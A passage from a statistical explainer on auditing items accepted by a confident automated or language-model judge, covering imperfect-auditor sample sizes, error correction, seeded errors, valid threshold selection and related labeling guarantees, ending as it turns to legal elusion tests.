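The audit size grows almost exactly in proportion to 1/Se, so the rule of three becomes 3/(t · Se), or 750 items at 80% sensitivity. Audits that allow errors grow by the same factor, so the audit of 1,829 items that allows four errors would need about 2,290.

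Auditing 748 items instead of 598 takes only five more hours at two minutes per item, so moderately careless auditors are a manageable problem if the owner knows what share of errors they miss. The relevant sensitivity is their average chance of catching an error in the accepted pool, where errors may be harder to recognise than elsewhere.

### False alarms and adjudication

An auditor who wrongly flags correct items causes the opposite problem. If an auditor wrongly flags 0.5% of correct items, then in an audit of 598 items from a flawless pool, they would record about three errors on average and at least one 95% of the time. This auditor would therefore fail a flawless pool in a zero-error audit as often as a perfect auditor would fail a pool at the target error rate.

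The usual remedy is *adjudication*, in which a senior expert or a panel re-examines every flagged item and removes the false alarms. This takes little work because auditors flag few items. It doesn't catch missed errors, because the adjudicators never see the items the auditors passed.

Adjudication can add to the missed errors if the panel overrules a correct flag. The US Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service (USDA APHIS) warns that confirmatory tests bring specificity close to 100% but lower sensitivity, so the sample size must reflect the sensitivity of the whole procedure. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) multiplies the sensitivities of the successive steps. If auditors recognise 80% of errors and the panel confirms 95% of those, the combined sensitivity is 76% and the audit needs 787 clean items. The owner can limit this loss by counting an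 item as wrong whenever the panel can't agree.

Having two auditors read every item takes more readings than auditing more items with one auditor each. If each auditor recognises 80% of errors and they miss errors independently, at least one of them recognises 96%. The audit then needs 623 items and 1,246 readings, compared with 748 items read once each. In general, double reading takes 1/(1 − Se/2) times as many readings, where Se is the proportion of errors each auditor recognises. It makes sense mainly when the pool is too small to supply more items.

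### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for q gives an estimate of the true error rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan–Gladen correction*. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same correction for language models that grade other models' answers.

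Suppose an auditor with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity flags 5 of 598 items, or 0.84%. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 0.42%. If the auditor's specificity is actually 99.7%, the estimate rises to 0.67%, which is above the target. This small difference in specificity matters because false alarms can make up most of the flags when errors are rare. Sensitivity has less effect: lowering it from 80% to 70%, with specificity still at 99.5%, raises the estimate only from 0.42% to 0.48%.

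If the auditor flags only two items, the estimate is −0.21%. Sergeant explains that a negative estimate suggests the specificity is higher than assumed. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) also got negative estimates when using a language model to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the model's specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

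The correction gives an estimate, not an upper bound, so the owner can't certify a pool with it alone. If flagged errors are adjudicated, the owner can avoid most of this problem by setting specificity (Sp) to 1 and dividing the Clopper–Pearson bound by sensitivity (Se).

### Surveys for freedom from disease

Veterinary researchers have developed the most complete theory of audits with imperfect auditors. A country that exports cattle may have to show that a herd is free of a disease, using a blood test that misses some infected animals and wrongly flags some healthy ones. A sample cannot prove that no animal is infected, so the survey's designers choose a *design prevalence*, the lowest infection rate the survey must be able to detect, which corresponds to the target rate t.

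Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, observed that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Their method drops both assumptions. Green (2025), in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. The number of infected animals in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution.
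2. Each infected animal tests positive with probability Se, and each healthy one with probability 1 − Sp.
3. Adding the true and false positives gives the distribution of all positive results.

The survey then needs a sample size n and a cut-point c, another name for the acceptance number. Green's program finds them with the same kind of search as in acceptance sampling, raising c from zero until infected herds usually fail and healthy ones usually pass. AusVet's online calculator *FreeCalc* also finds both numbers by Cameron and Baldock's method.

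One example is a herd of 265 animals in which foot-and-mouth disease, if present, would infect at least 30%. With a test that has 98% sensitivity and specificity, the survey must test 14 animals, and the herd passes if at most one tests positive. Allowing no positives would require testing fewer animals, but false positives would make too many healthy herds fail.

The same method shows how much adjudication shrinks the audit in the running example. An auditor with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity flags about 0.9% of items in a pool at the target rate and 0.5% in a flawless pool. To have a 95% chance of failing the first pool and a 95% chance of passing the second, the auditor would have to read about 4,660 items and pass a pool with up to 31 flags. If adjudication removes every false alarm and keeps every true error, 748 items are enough, and the panel would re-examine only about four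 to seven of them.

For small pools without false alarms, Sergeant divides the earlier finite-pool formula by Se, so ruling out m or more wrong items among N takes

n = (N / Se) · (1 − δ^(1/m))

clean items. At 80% sensitivity this is 747 for the pool of 80,000. For a pool of 1,000 it is 564, compared with 450 for perfect auditors. If m is 1, the formula asks for more items than the pool contains. Auditors who read the whole pool would still overlook a single wrong item 20% of the time, so they can't claim with 95% confidence that the pool has no errors. They can claim that it has at most one, because they would overlook two errors only 4% of the time.

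Reviewers can also miss errors when they check every item in a pool that failed its audit. If 2% of the items are wrong and reviewers recognise 80% of the errors, 0.4% of the items are still wrong after the review.

### Measuring auditor sensitivity

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out that one human label per item can't determine a model's true accuracy if the reviewers' reliability is unknown. Auditing more items only makes the estimate of the observed error rate more precise, so the owner has to measure the auditors' sensitivity separately.

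To estimate how often auditors catch errors, the owner can plant *seeded errors*, items already known to be wrong, among the audited items without telling the auditors which they are. The share of these seeds that the auditors flag estimates their sensitivity. The owner then removes the seeds from the results before counting the errors in the pool.

Another way to estimate auditors' sensitivity, the share of errors they catch, is to have a more careful panel reread items they have already reviewed, as laboratories do when they rescreen cervical smears. This works poorly when the pool has few errors. A sample of 598 items from a pool at the target error rate contains about three wrong items. Even if the first auditor caught all three, we could conclude with 97.5% confidence only that sensitivity is above 29%. Rereading escalated items provides far more errors, but only ones the judge had doubts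 about.

Neither method measures sensitivity exactly, so the owner should use a lower confidence limit instead of the estimate. The owner also has to divide δ between the two measurements, as with claims about several languages. The final bound on p is the upper bound on q divided by the lower limit for Se.

Suppose auditors recognise 90 of 100 seeded errors and the owner gives each measurement half of the 5%. The lower Clopper–Pearson limit for 90 out of 100, at 97.5% confidence, is 82.4%. The audit size is then

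n ≥ ln 0.025 / ln(1 − 0.005 × 0.824) = 893.8,

or 894 clean items. If the owner had treated the 90% as exact, the answer would have been 665. An unequal split is cheaper. With 1% for sensitivity and 4% for the audit, the lower limit falls to about 81%, but the audit needs only about 800 items, plus the 100 seeds.

Recognising every seed doesn't prove perfect sensitivity. If auditors recognise 50 out of 50, the lower limit on their sensitivity is 92.9% at 97.5% confidence. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) also warns against treating an estimated sensitivity of 100% as known, and concludes that 48 calibration items per condition were too few for a precise corrected result.

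Green's program can also account for uncertain test accuracy by giving sensitivity and specificity a probability distribution. For a foot-and-mouth disease test with a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of about 97%, estimated from the equivalent of 73 infected and 110 healthy animals, the required sample is 19 animals, with two positives allowed. Green found that uncertainty about specificity affects the required sample much more than uncertainty about sensitivity. For a cautious design, Green suggests using a low percentile of each distribution, such as the 5th, which is similar to using a lower confidence limit.

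Seeding can change how auditors behave. Green notes that a test's accuracy may vary with how common the disease is, for example because pathologists accept positive results more readily where many patients are ill. If 100 of 900 items are seeds, auditors see errors about twenty times as often as they would in a pool with errors at the target rate, and may become more alert or more willing to flag items. Spreading the seeds over several audits would make the test more realistic.

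### Does seeing the judge's verdict sway the auditor?

An auditor who tends to agree with the judge will tend to miss errors in the accepted pool. This *agreement bias* also reduces false alarms, so the audit seems to run more smoothly as it becomes less informative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its own human labels have this problem because the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, "which anchors toward it".

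If seeing the judge's verdict lowered auditors' sensitivity from 80% to 50%, the audit would need 1,197 clean items instead of 748. The owner can measure the effect by showing the verdict on a randomly chosen half of the seeded errors and hiding it on the rest. If auditors recognise 80 out of 100 errors without the verdict and 50 out of 100 with it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

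Hiding the judge's verdict from auditors throughout is simpler. Auditors give their own answer to the original question, such as whether a video breaks the rules, and a program compares it with the judge's. This gives the panel more disagreements to resolve, because every auditor mistake now creates one. The panel should see both answers without knowing which came from the judge. Auditors may also relax if they know that every item comes from the confident pool. The owner can prevent this by mixing in some escalated items.

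### Language models as auditors

A second language model could audit far more items than experts can, and human labels would be needed only to measure its sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction this way. Its confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the model's verdicts and the human-labelled calibration set, but it assumes the human labels are correct. In one example, the model recognises 70% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and about 200 calibration labels give an interval just under ten percentage points wide. That may be good enough for a benchmark score, but it is nearly twenty times the 0.5% target.

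Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, come closer to an audit, because they test whether a failure rate is below a limit. They convert the target t into the share of items that the model would flag at that rate:

t′ = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) · t.

The pool passes if the model flags a share of items far enough below t′ to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the model's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). One study found that its test was much less likely to pass a good system when Se and Sp had to be estimated than when both were known exactly. One of its comparisons used a failure limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 model verdicts.

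At a limit of 0.5%, estimating the false alarm rate takes more human work than it saves. Suppose a model reads the entire pool, flags 80% of wrong items and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. It would flag 1.4% of a pool with an error rate of 0.5%, and 1% of a flawless pool. Under the formula used by Feng and colleagues, experts would need to label more than 1,700 correct items for the flawless pool to pass even half the time. Those items should resemble the pool, so the natural way to get them is to draw them from it at random. But labeling 1,700 random items from the pool is already a direct audit, almost three times as large as the 598-item one.

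Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate a language model as a checker with the number needed to measure accuracy directly. Eight models checked one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, giving 56 pairs. Using a model as the checker reduced the number of human labels in only six of those pairs, and in none of the pairs on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. The comparison also favors the models because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate on.

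A model may be more useful as a first reader, with experts checking the items it flags. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 40.2% of wrong answers and flagged 15.6% of right ones. If it did equally well on the accepted pool, it would need to read 1,001 items, and experts would check only the 156 or so it flagged. The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that the model would recognise the same share of the pool's errors.

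### Errors that fool both the judge and the auditor

The judge was confident about every wrong item in the accepted pool, so these are not typical errors. If whatever misled the judge also misleads the auditor, the auditor's sensitivity is lower in this pool than the sensitivity measured elsewhere.

Suppose the judge gives 4,000 wrong verdicts, 3,600 on escalated items and 400 in the pool. Experts recognise 95% of the errors on escalated items but only 50% of those in the pool. Their sensitivity across all 4,000 errors is 90.5%, and an owner who used this figure would audit 661 items. A pool at the target rate would then pass 19% of the time instead of 5%. Typical seeded errors can be even more misleading, because an owner who makes them by reversing correct verdicts on easy items will mostly measure how well auditors notice obvious mistakes.

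Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the pool and the calibration set contain different shares of wrong answers, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether a judge is equally reliable on different models' answers. It measured reliability as Se + Sp − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3, and a second judge showed a similar gap. On mathematics questions, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. A sensitivity measured on one source of errors may therefore be badly wrong for another.

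The risk of missed errors is greatest when the auditor is also a language model. The panel of three language models repeated 82 of 84 confident errors by the judge JEV, so as an auditor it would have caught only two, a sensitivity of 2.4%. At that sensitivity, a zero-error audit would need about 25,000 items instead of 1,001. If the panel also wrongly flagged 15.6% of correct items, experts would have to check about 3,900 flagged items, compared with 598 items in a direct audit. Some of the 82 may be mistakes in the reference answers, so the true sensitivity could be higher.

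Calibrating a model against human labels can overstate its sensitivity. Suppose experts recognise 80% of the pool's errors, and a model recognises three quarters of those but none of the errors that the experts miss. Its sensitivity is 75% when measured against the experts' labels, but its true sensitivity is 60%. Choi and colleagues give a correction for this, but it assumes that the human and the model err independently on items of the same true status, which is false in this example.

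No statistical correction can account for errors that no auditor would recognise, because two pools that differ only in such errors produce the same audit results. The owner can reduce the risk by giving auditors evidence that the judge did not have, such as the original document behind a summary or a bank record behind an invoice. The best seeds (known errors planted to test the auditors) are confident mistakes by the same judge that were discovered outside the audit, for example through customer complaints.

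## Can the audit also set the acceptance threshold?

The same audit labels can be used to set the acceptance threshold and certify the pool above it, as long as the calculation accounts for how the threshold was chosen. If the owner tries several thresholds, keeps the one with the best audit result and reports its ordinary 95% bound, bad pools will pass more than 5% of the time.

### Picking the threshold that looks clean

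If the threshold is fixed in advance, the Clopper–Pearson bound falls below the true error rate in at most 5% of audits, when the sample contains unusually few errors. An owner who compares thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest observed error rate is more likely to pick such a sample, so the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

Suppose experts audit 1,829 random items and the owner considers five thresholds. From the strictest threshold to the loosest, the number of audited items above each is 598, 947, 1,258, 1,549 and 1,829. Suppose also that the confidence score does not predict errors in this range, so the error rate is exactly 0.5% above every threshold. Each threshold alone would pass about 5% of the time, but at least one of the five would pass 11.9% of the time.

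The five samples overlap, which keeps the figure from being higher. The problem is much worse if the owner can freely choose which items to drop. Suppose the pool covers 40 topics of equal size, each with a 1% error rate, and experts audit 25 items per topic. About nine topics will show an error. If the owner sends those nine to human reviewers and keeps the other 31, the remaining audited items, about 775, are all correct, and the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.39%. The true error rate among the accepted items is still 1%, because the nine topics were no worse than the rest. More than 99% of such audits would end in a false certificate, since the owner needs only 24 clean topics to get 600 clean items.

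### Auditing again after a failure

Repeating a failed audit has the same effect. A pool with an error rate exactly at the target passes a single audit of 598 items 5% of the time. If the owner keeps drawing fresh samples from it until one is clean, the chance of a pass within ten audits is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

| Audits allowed | Pool at 0.1% passes | Pool at 0.5% passes | Pool at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
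| 1 | 55% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 98% | 23% | 1.2% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 40% | 2.4% |

Repeating the audit mostly lets in pools with error rates near the target, while a pool at twice the target rate still rarely passes. But an owner who reports only the clean audit leaves out the evidence from the failed ones. Ten audits of a pool at the target rate would find about 30 errors in 5,980 items, and none of those errors would be reported.

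Changing the pipeline between audits doesn't solve this. If the owner rewrites the judge's prompt after each failure and the changes achieve nothing, each version still has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten versions will pass. A customer who sees only the last audit can't detect this and should ask how many came before it.

An owner who expects to need several attempts can divide δ among them, as with claims about several languages. The first audit might get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later audit half the share of the one before. These shares sum to less than 5% however many audits there are. The first three audits need 736, 875 and 1,013 clean items, and each further audit needs about 138 more than the one before.

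Adding items to a failed audit is a milder form of the same mistake. Extending the audit once, from 598 to 947 items, raises the chance of passing a pool at the target error rate only to 7.6%. If the owner is also willing to go on to 1,258, 1,549 and 1,829 items as more errors turn up, the chance is 11.9%. The figure is the same for the five thresholds because in both cases the owner checks a growing sample at five points and can claim success at any of them. With an endless supply of items, an owner who kept adding more would eventually pass every pool at the target rate.

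An owner who may want a second sample should plan for it before the audit by using double sampling, which keeps the overall chance of passing such a pool below 5%.

### Fresh labels, or a smaller δ for each threshold

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold with one set of labels and certify it with another:

1. Experts label a tuning sample, and the owner uses it in any way to choose a threshold.
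2. The owner freezes the threshold and the list of items it accepts.
3. Experts audit a new random sample from that list.
4. The owner computes the bound from the new labels alone.

Careless tuning can make this audit more likely to fail, but it can't raise the chance of a false certificate above 5%, because the labels used to compute the bound were not used for tuning. The owner can also tune the prompt, the model or the list of topics. However, a tuning sample of 500 items takes about 17 hours of expert time and does not count towards the 598.

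The owner can use the same labels to choose a threshold and bound its error rate by listing the candidate thresholds before seeing any labels and dividing δ equally among them. With ten candidates, each gets 0.5%, and a threshold passes if at least 1,058 audited items lie above it and all are correct. One sample can serve all ten thresholds because every item above a strict threshold is also above the looser ones, whereas ten languages would need ten separate samples of that size. The chance that any of the ten bounds is too low is at most 5%, so the owner may pick whichever passing threshold accepts the most items. Increasing the list from ten candidates to 1,001 raises the number of correct items a threshold needs only from 1,058 to 1,976.

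### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing δ at all:

1. Before seeing any audit labels, the owner fixes the audit size and lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. Experts audit a random sample of the items accepted at the loosest threshold.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, the owner counts the audited items above it, counts the errors among them, and computes the ordinary 95% bound.
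4. If the bound is below the target, the owner moves to the next threshold.
5. At the first failure the owner stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

Suppose a judge's confidence is at least 0.90 on 80,000 items, and experts audit 1,600 of them.

| Threshold | Items accepted | Audited items above it | Errors | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40,000 | 800 | 0 | 0.37% | pass |
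| 0.97 | 55,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 0.43% | pass |
| 0.95 | 65,000 | 1,300 | 2 | 0.48% | pass |
| 0.90 | 80,000 | 1,600 | 5 | 0.66% | fail |

The owner sets the threshold at 0.95, accepts 65,000 items and sends the other 15,000 to reviewers. If the owner had divided δ equally among the four thresholds, the owner could not have certified any of them. With 1.25% for each threshold, the bounds for the three strictest would have been 0.55%, 0.58% and 0.62%.

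Each test can use the full 5% because the owner can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test. A threshold is bad if the error rate among its accepted items is at or above the target, so certifying any threshold before the first bad one is correct. The first bad threshold passes at most 5% of the time, and if it fails, the owner stops testing. The chance of certifying any bad threshold is therefore at most 5%.

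This argument requires only that the order does not depend on the audit labels. The owner can base the order on confidence scores, on the number of items at each threshold or on labels from an earlier audit. The argument fails if the owner looks at the new results and starts with the threshold where they are best, because which bad threshold comes first would then depend on chance. The error rate doesn't have to rise steadily as the threshold loosens, but if it is unexpectedly high near the start of the order, the procedure will probably stop early and accept fewer items than it could have.

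Starting with the strictest threshold has a drawback when errors are rare. The pool above that threshold probably has the lowest error rate, but it also has the fewest audited items. If the single error above 0.97 had also been above 0.99, the first bound would have been 0.59% and the owner would have had to stop with nothing certified, even though the 1,100 items above 0.97, with one error, would have passed on their own. An owner should therefore leave out any threshold that is unlikely to have enough audited items above it. A 0.5% target requires at least 598, and that number is enough only if the audit finds no errors among them.

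### From image classifiers to language-model judges

Work on choosing thresholds this way began with *selective classification*, in which a model may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk. It sorts m labelled items by confidence and runs a binary search for the loosest threshold that meets the target, trying a looser threshold after each pass and a stricter one after each failure. The search takes about log₂ m steps, and each step uses the exact binomial bound with δ divided by the number of steps.

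They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with about 5,000 labelled images and a δ of 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the larger ImageNet collection, they guaranteed with 99.9% probability an error rate of at most 2%, with the network answering almost 60% of images. An ImageNet answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses.

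The proof sketch has a gap because it assumes the thresholds in the search are fixed, when each one after the first depends on earlier results. With 5,000 labels, the search takes 13 steps but could end at any of thousands of thresholds, so dividing δ by 13 may not be enough. A fixed sequence of thresholds doesn't have this problem.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a general framework for choosing a threshold. For each candidate setting of a model, the owner tests the hypothesis that its error rate is above the target. In an audit, the p-value for this test is the probability of seeing no more errors than the experts found if the pool's error rate were exactly at the target. The owner can use any testing procedure that keeps the chance of even one false pass below δ, such as dividing δ equally among the candidates (the *Bonferroni correction*) or fixed-sequence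 testing.

The framework also covers models with several settings to tune, where no order is obvious. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning an order from a separate set of labels, or starting the sequence at several points and dividing δ among them. In another variant, when a setting passes, its share of δ is added to its neighbours' shares, which makes them easier to certify. In their experiments, fixed-sequence testing was much better at finding usable settings than dividing δ equally. In one test, they used 5,000 labelled ImageNet pictures to choose among 1,001 thresholds, with a target of 15% and 90% confidence, and left out thresholds with fewer than 25 labelled pictures above them.

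*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied fixed-sequence testing to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. Each pair goes first to Mistral-7B, a cheap judge. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, then to GPT-4, and if GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no verdict. To measure confidence, Jung et al. prompted each judge several times, using example preferences from a different simulated annotator each time, and averaged the probabilities. They divided δ among the three judges and set each judge's threshold using only the labelled pairs that earlier judges had passed on to it.

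In their main tests, Jung and colleagues used 500 human-labelled pairs and a δ of 10%, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. For comparison, they also chose thresholds by *point estimate*, taking the loosest threshold whose observed error rate on the labelled pairs was below the target.

| Material and target | Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
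| Summaries, at most 10% disagreement with people | Point estimate, GPT-4 alone | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Summaries, at most 10% disagreement with people | Three judges, fixed sequence | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, at most 15% disagreement | Point estimate, GPT-4 alone | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot answers, at most 15% disagreement | Three judges, fixed sequence | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The point estimate missed the target in about half of the runs, as one would expect if the threshold is set where the observed rate just meets the target. Fixed-sequence testing met the target in about 91% of runs, close to the intended 90%, and judged about as many pairs as the point estimate did. GPT-4 had to decide only 17.5% of the pairs of chatbot answers. The success rate stayed above 90% when the labelled pairs and the test pairs contained answers from different chatbots.

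These targets are 20 to 30 times looser than 0.5%. Even with one judge, 500 labels would be too few for a 0.5% target. With three judges and 95% joint confidence, each judge would need its own 817 audited items with no errors.

### Guarantees for the whole dataset

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, limit the share of wrong labels in a finished dataset, including the items that experts labelled. Their method, known as PAC labeling, needs a model's label and an uncertainty score for every item:

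1. Experts label a random sample from the whole dataset.
2. For each possible cut-off, the owner uses these labels to compute a 95% upper bound on the share of the whole dataset that lies at or below the cut-off and has a wrong model label.
3. The owner finds the lowest cut-off where this bound exceeds the target.
4. Experts label every item at or above that cut-off, and the model's labels stand for the rest.

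The method computes a bound for every cut-off but doesn't divide δ among them. Raising the cut-off can only add wrong labels, so there is one point where the true share first exceeds the target. The owner can accept too many labels only if the bound at that point is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. This is essentially the argument for fixed-sequence testing.

Candès and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each of several datasets with a target of 5%. The last column gives the error rate that 95% of the runs did not exceed.

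| Task | Model | Error rate of the model alone | Items that experts labelled, on average | Error rate of the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 86% | 4.1% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 72% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 82% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 40% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet v2 | ResNet-152 | 35.3% | 61% | 4.7% |

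A cut-off chosen by rule of thumb was unreliable. Sending every item with an uncertainty of at least 10% to experts left 3.0% of the news articles mislabelled, but 10.1% of the headlines. When Candès and colleagues used a normal approximation for the bound in step 2, experts labelled fewer items, but the figures in the last column rose to between 5.1% and 5.9%, all above the target.

Better uncertainty scores save far more work. For the news articles, using GPT-4o alone saved experts 14% of the labels, and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved them 8%. They saved 42% with a small model trained to choose between the two for each article and produce a new uncertainty score.

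A dataset can have a low error rate overall even if the accepted pool has a high one. In the news example, the model's labels were accepted for only about 14% of the articles. If 4.1% of all articles are mislabeled and all the errors are in that 14%, nearly 30% of the accepted labels are wrong. This may be fine for a researcher who wants the dataset as a whole, but not for an owner who has to vouch for the accepted labels.

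### Guarantees on average

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, do limit the error rate among accepted labels, but only on average. Their method is called Conformal Labeling:

1. Experts label n random items and find that the model got n₀ of them wrong.
2. Each of the m unlabelled items gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of the n₀ known mistakes on which the model was even more confident. A small value means that the model is rarely this confident when it is wrong.
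3. The owner sorts the items by p-value, smallest first, and accepts the first j, where j is the largest number that satisfies

[m · (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) · p_j] / j ≤ α.

p_j is the p-value of item j in the sorted list, and α is the target error rate. The term m · (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) estimates how many of the m labels are wrong. Multiplying it by p_j estimates how many of those wrong labels the owner would accept, and dividing by j turns this into an error rate. The owner accepts as many items as possible while keeping the estimated error rate within α.

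Huang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. For images and multiple-choice questions, they used 1,000 expert labels and a target error rate of 10%. With the image classifier DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, the method accepted 72.8% of labels, and 9.98% of those were wrong on average. With Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, it accepted 80.1%, with 9.96% wrong. On hard mathematics problems, with a target of 5%, it accepted 51.3% of the answers by a DeepSeek model, with 4.7% wrong. Results varied much less from run to run with 500 expert labels than with 100, but increasing the number to 1,000 helped only a little.

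The method accepted more labels than Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, which accepted 66.1% on the same ImageNet test, with 7.7% of those wrong. Part of this gain comes from the method's weaker guarantee, because keeping the error rate below 10% in most runs requires aiming for an average below 10%.

The difference matters more for rare errors. With a target of 0.5%, if experts label 199 random items and find no mistakes, the formula accepts every remaining label. A dataset with 1% wrong labels produces a clean sample of that size 13.5% of the time, and the owner then accepts a pool with twice the target error rate. The average over all possible samples is still at most 0.5%, because the method accepts much less when the experts find mistakes. The average outgoing quality limit used in factories is similar, and neither guarantee bounds the error rate of a particular pool.

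### Guarantees for a changing stream

All these methods assume that the labelled items are representative of the rest. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) drops this assumption for items that arrive in batches and change over time. In its example, a pathologist moves across a tissue slide while a model labels the cells. The mix of cell types can change abruptly between regions, so a threshold that suited earlier regions may be wrong for later ones.

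Their method, CARED, handles each batch in four steps:

1. For each cell, the model lists every cell type whose score is above the current cut-off for that type.
2. Experts review a random 10% of the batch.
3. Among the other cells, the owner accepts the model's label if the list has at most one type. (If the list is empty, the label is the type with the highest score.) The remaining cells keep their lists for an expert to resolve later.
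4. The owner uses the reviewed cells to adjust the cut-offs for the next batch.

The adjustment follows a simple rule for each cell type:

new level = old level + γ · Σ (α − miss),

where α is the target, γ is a step size, and miss is 1 if a reviewed cell's true type was not on its list and 0 if it was. The sum covers the reviewed cells of that type. If too many lists miss the true type, the level falls, the lists grow longer and the model labels fewer cells by itself in the next batch. Using audit labels to set a threshold is legitimate here because they affect only later batches. The cut-offs for each batch are final before anyone draws its audit sample.

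Zhang and colleagues tested CARED on slides of pancreas, lung and ovary tissue with 61,490 to 150,748 cells each, in batches of about 500 cells. They simulated expert review by revealing reference labels derived from gene activity. The cumulative error rate stayed below the 10% target. The share of cells that skipped review reached 70% for lung tissue, where the audits used about 6,100 labels. Almost no endocrine cells in the pancreas skipped review, because the model was unreliable on them. When they instead set the cut-offs once, from ten random batches, the final error rate on pancreas tissue varied widely around 10% over 200 repetitions, while CARED's stayed close to 10%.

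CARED was also tested on 1,374 colon cells that a trained annotator had labelled in 37 rounds. It used only about 137 of these labels, and its errors stayed near the target.

The guarantee holds only in the long run and gives no bound after a fixed number of batches. It also counts errors as a share of all cells in the stream, including those the model didn't label. If the model labelled 70% of the cells and its errors made up 10% of all cells, about 14% of the accepted labels would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues list both a bound for finite streams and control of errors among accepted cells as open problems.

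### Matching the guarantee to the claim

| Method | Error rate it limits | Strength of the guarantee | Items it covers | Expert labels in the main tests | Targets tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk (Geifman and El-Yaniv) | Accepted items | High probability | New items like the labelled ones | About 5,000 for CIFAR-10 | 1% to 6% |
| Fixed sequence for several judges (Jung and colleagues) | Accepted items | High probability | New items like the labelled ones | 500 | 10% to 30% |
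| PAC labeling (Candès and colleagues) | Whole dataset | High probability | A fixed dataset | 40% to 86% of all items | 5% in the main tests |
| Conformal Labeling (Huang and colleagues) | Accepted items | On average | New items like the labelled ones | 1,000 for images and multiple-choice questions | 5% and 10% |
| CARED (Zhang and colleagues) | All items in the stream | In the long run | A changing stream | 10% of all items | 1% to 20% |

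The claim in the running example is about the accepted items in one fixed pool, at 95% confidence. Fixed-sequence testing can support this claim if experts draw the audit sample at random from the items accepted at the loosest threshold. The sampled items that meet any stricter threshold are then a random sample of all the pool items that meet it, so the bound applies to the pool itself and not only to new items.

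PAC labeling can support the claim only indirectly, because it limits errors across the whole dataset rather than within the accepted pool. For 100,000 items, a limit of 0.4% allows 400 wrong verdicts. That is 0.5% of the pool if the method accepts 80,000 of the judge's verdicts, but 1% if it accepts only 40,000. The method decides how many to accept after experts have labelled the sample, so the limit for the pool isn't known in advance.

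## How do law, medicine and finance audit what nobody reviewed?

Lawyers read a random sample of the documents that a search left unread. US cytology laboratories reread at least a tenth of the cervical smears their staff called negative. Fraud departments can check a random share of the transactions their software would approve. Custom sets the usual sample size in law, and regulation sets it in medicine. For fraud detection, a 2026 study calculates how much evidence automation needs and how recent that evidence must be.

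### Elusion tests in lawsuits

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that are relevant to the case. Email archives are too large to read in full, so lawyers use search terms or a trained classifier to choose what to read. The *null set* contains the documents that the search didn't select and those that reviewers read and rejected. In an *elusion test*, lawyers read a random sample of the null set, and the share that proves relevant is the *elusion rate*. The null set corresponds to the accepted pool, and a relevant document in it corresponds to a wrong item.

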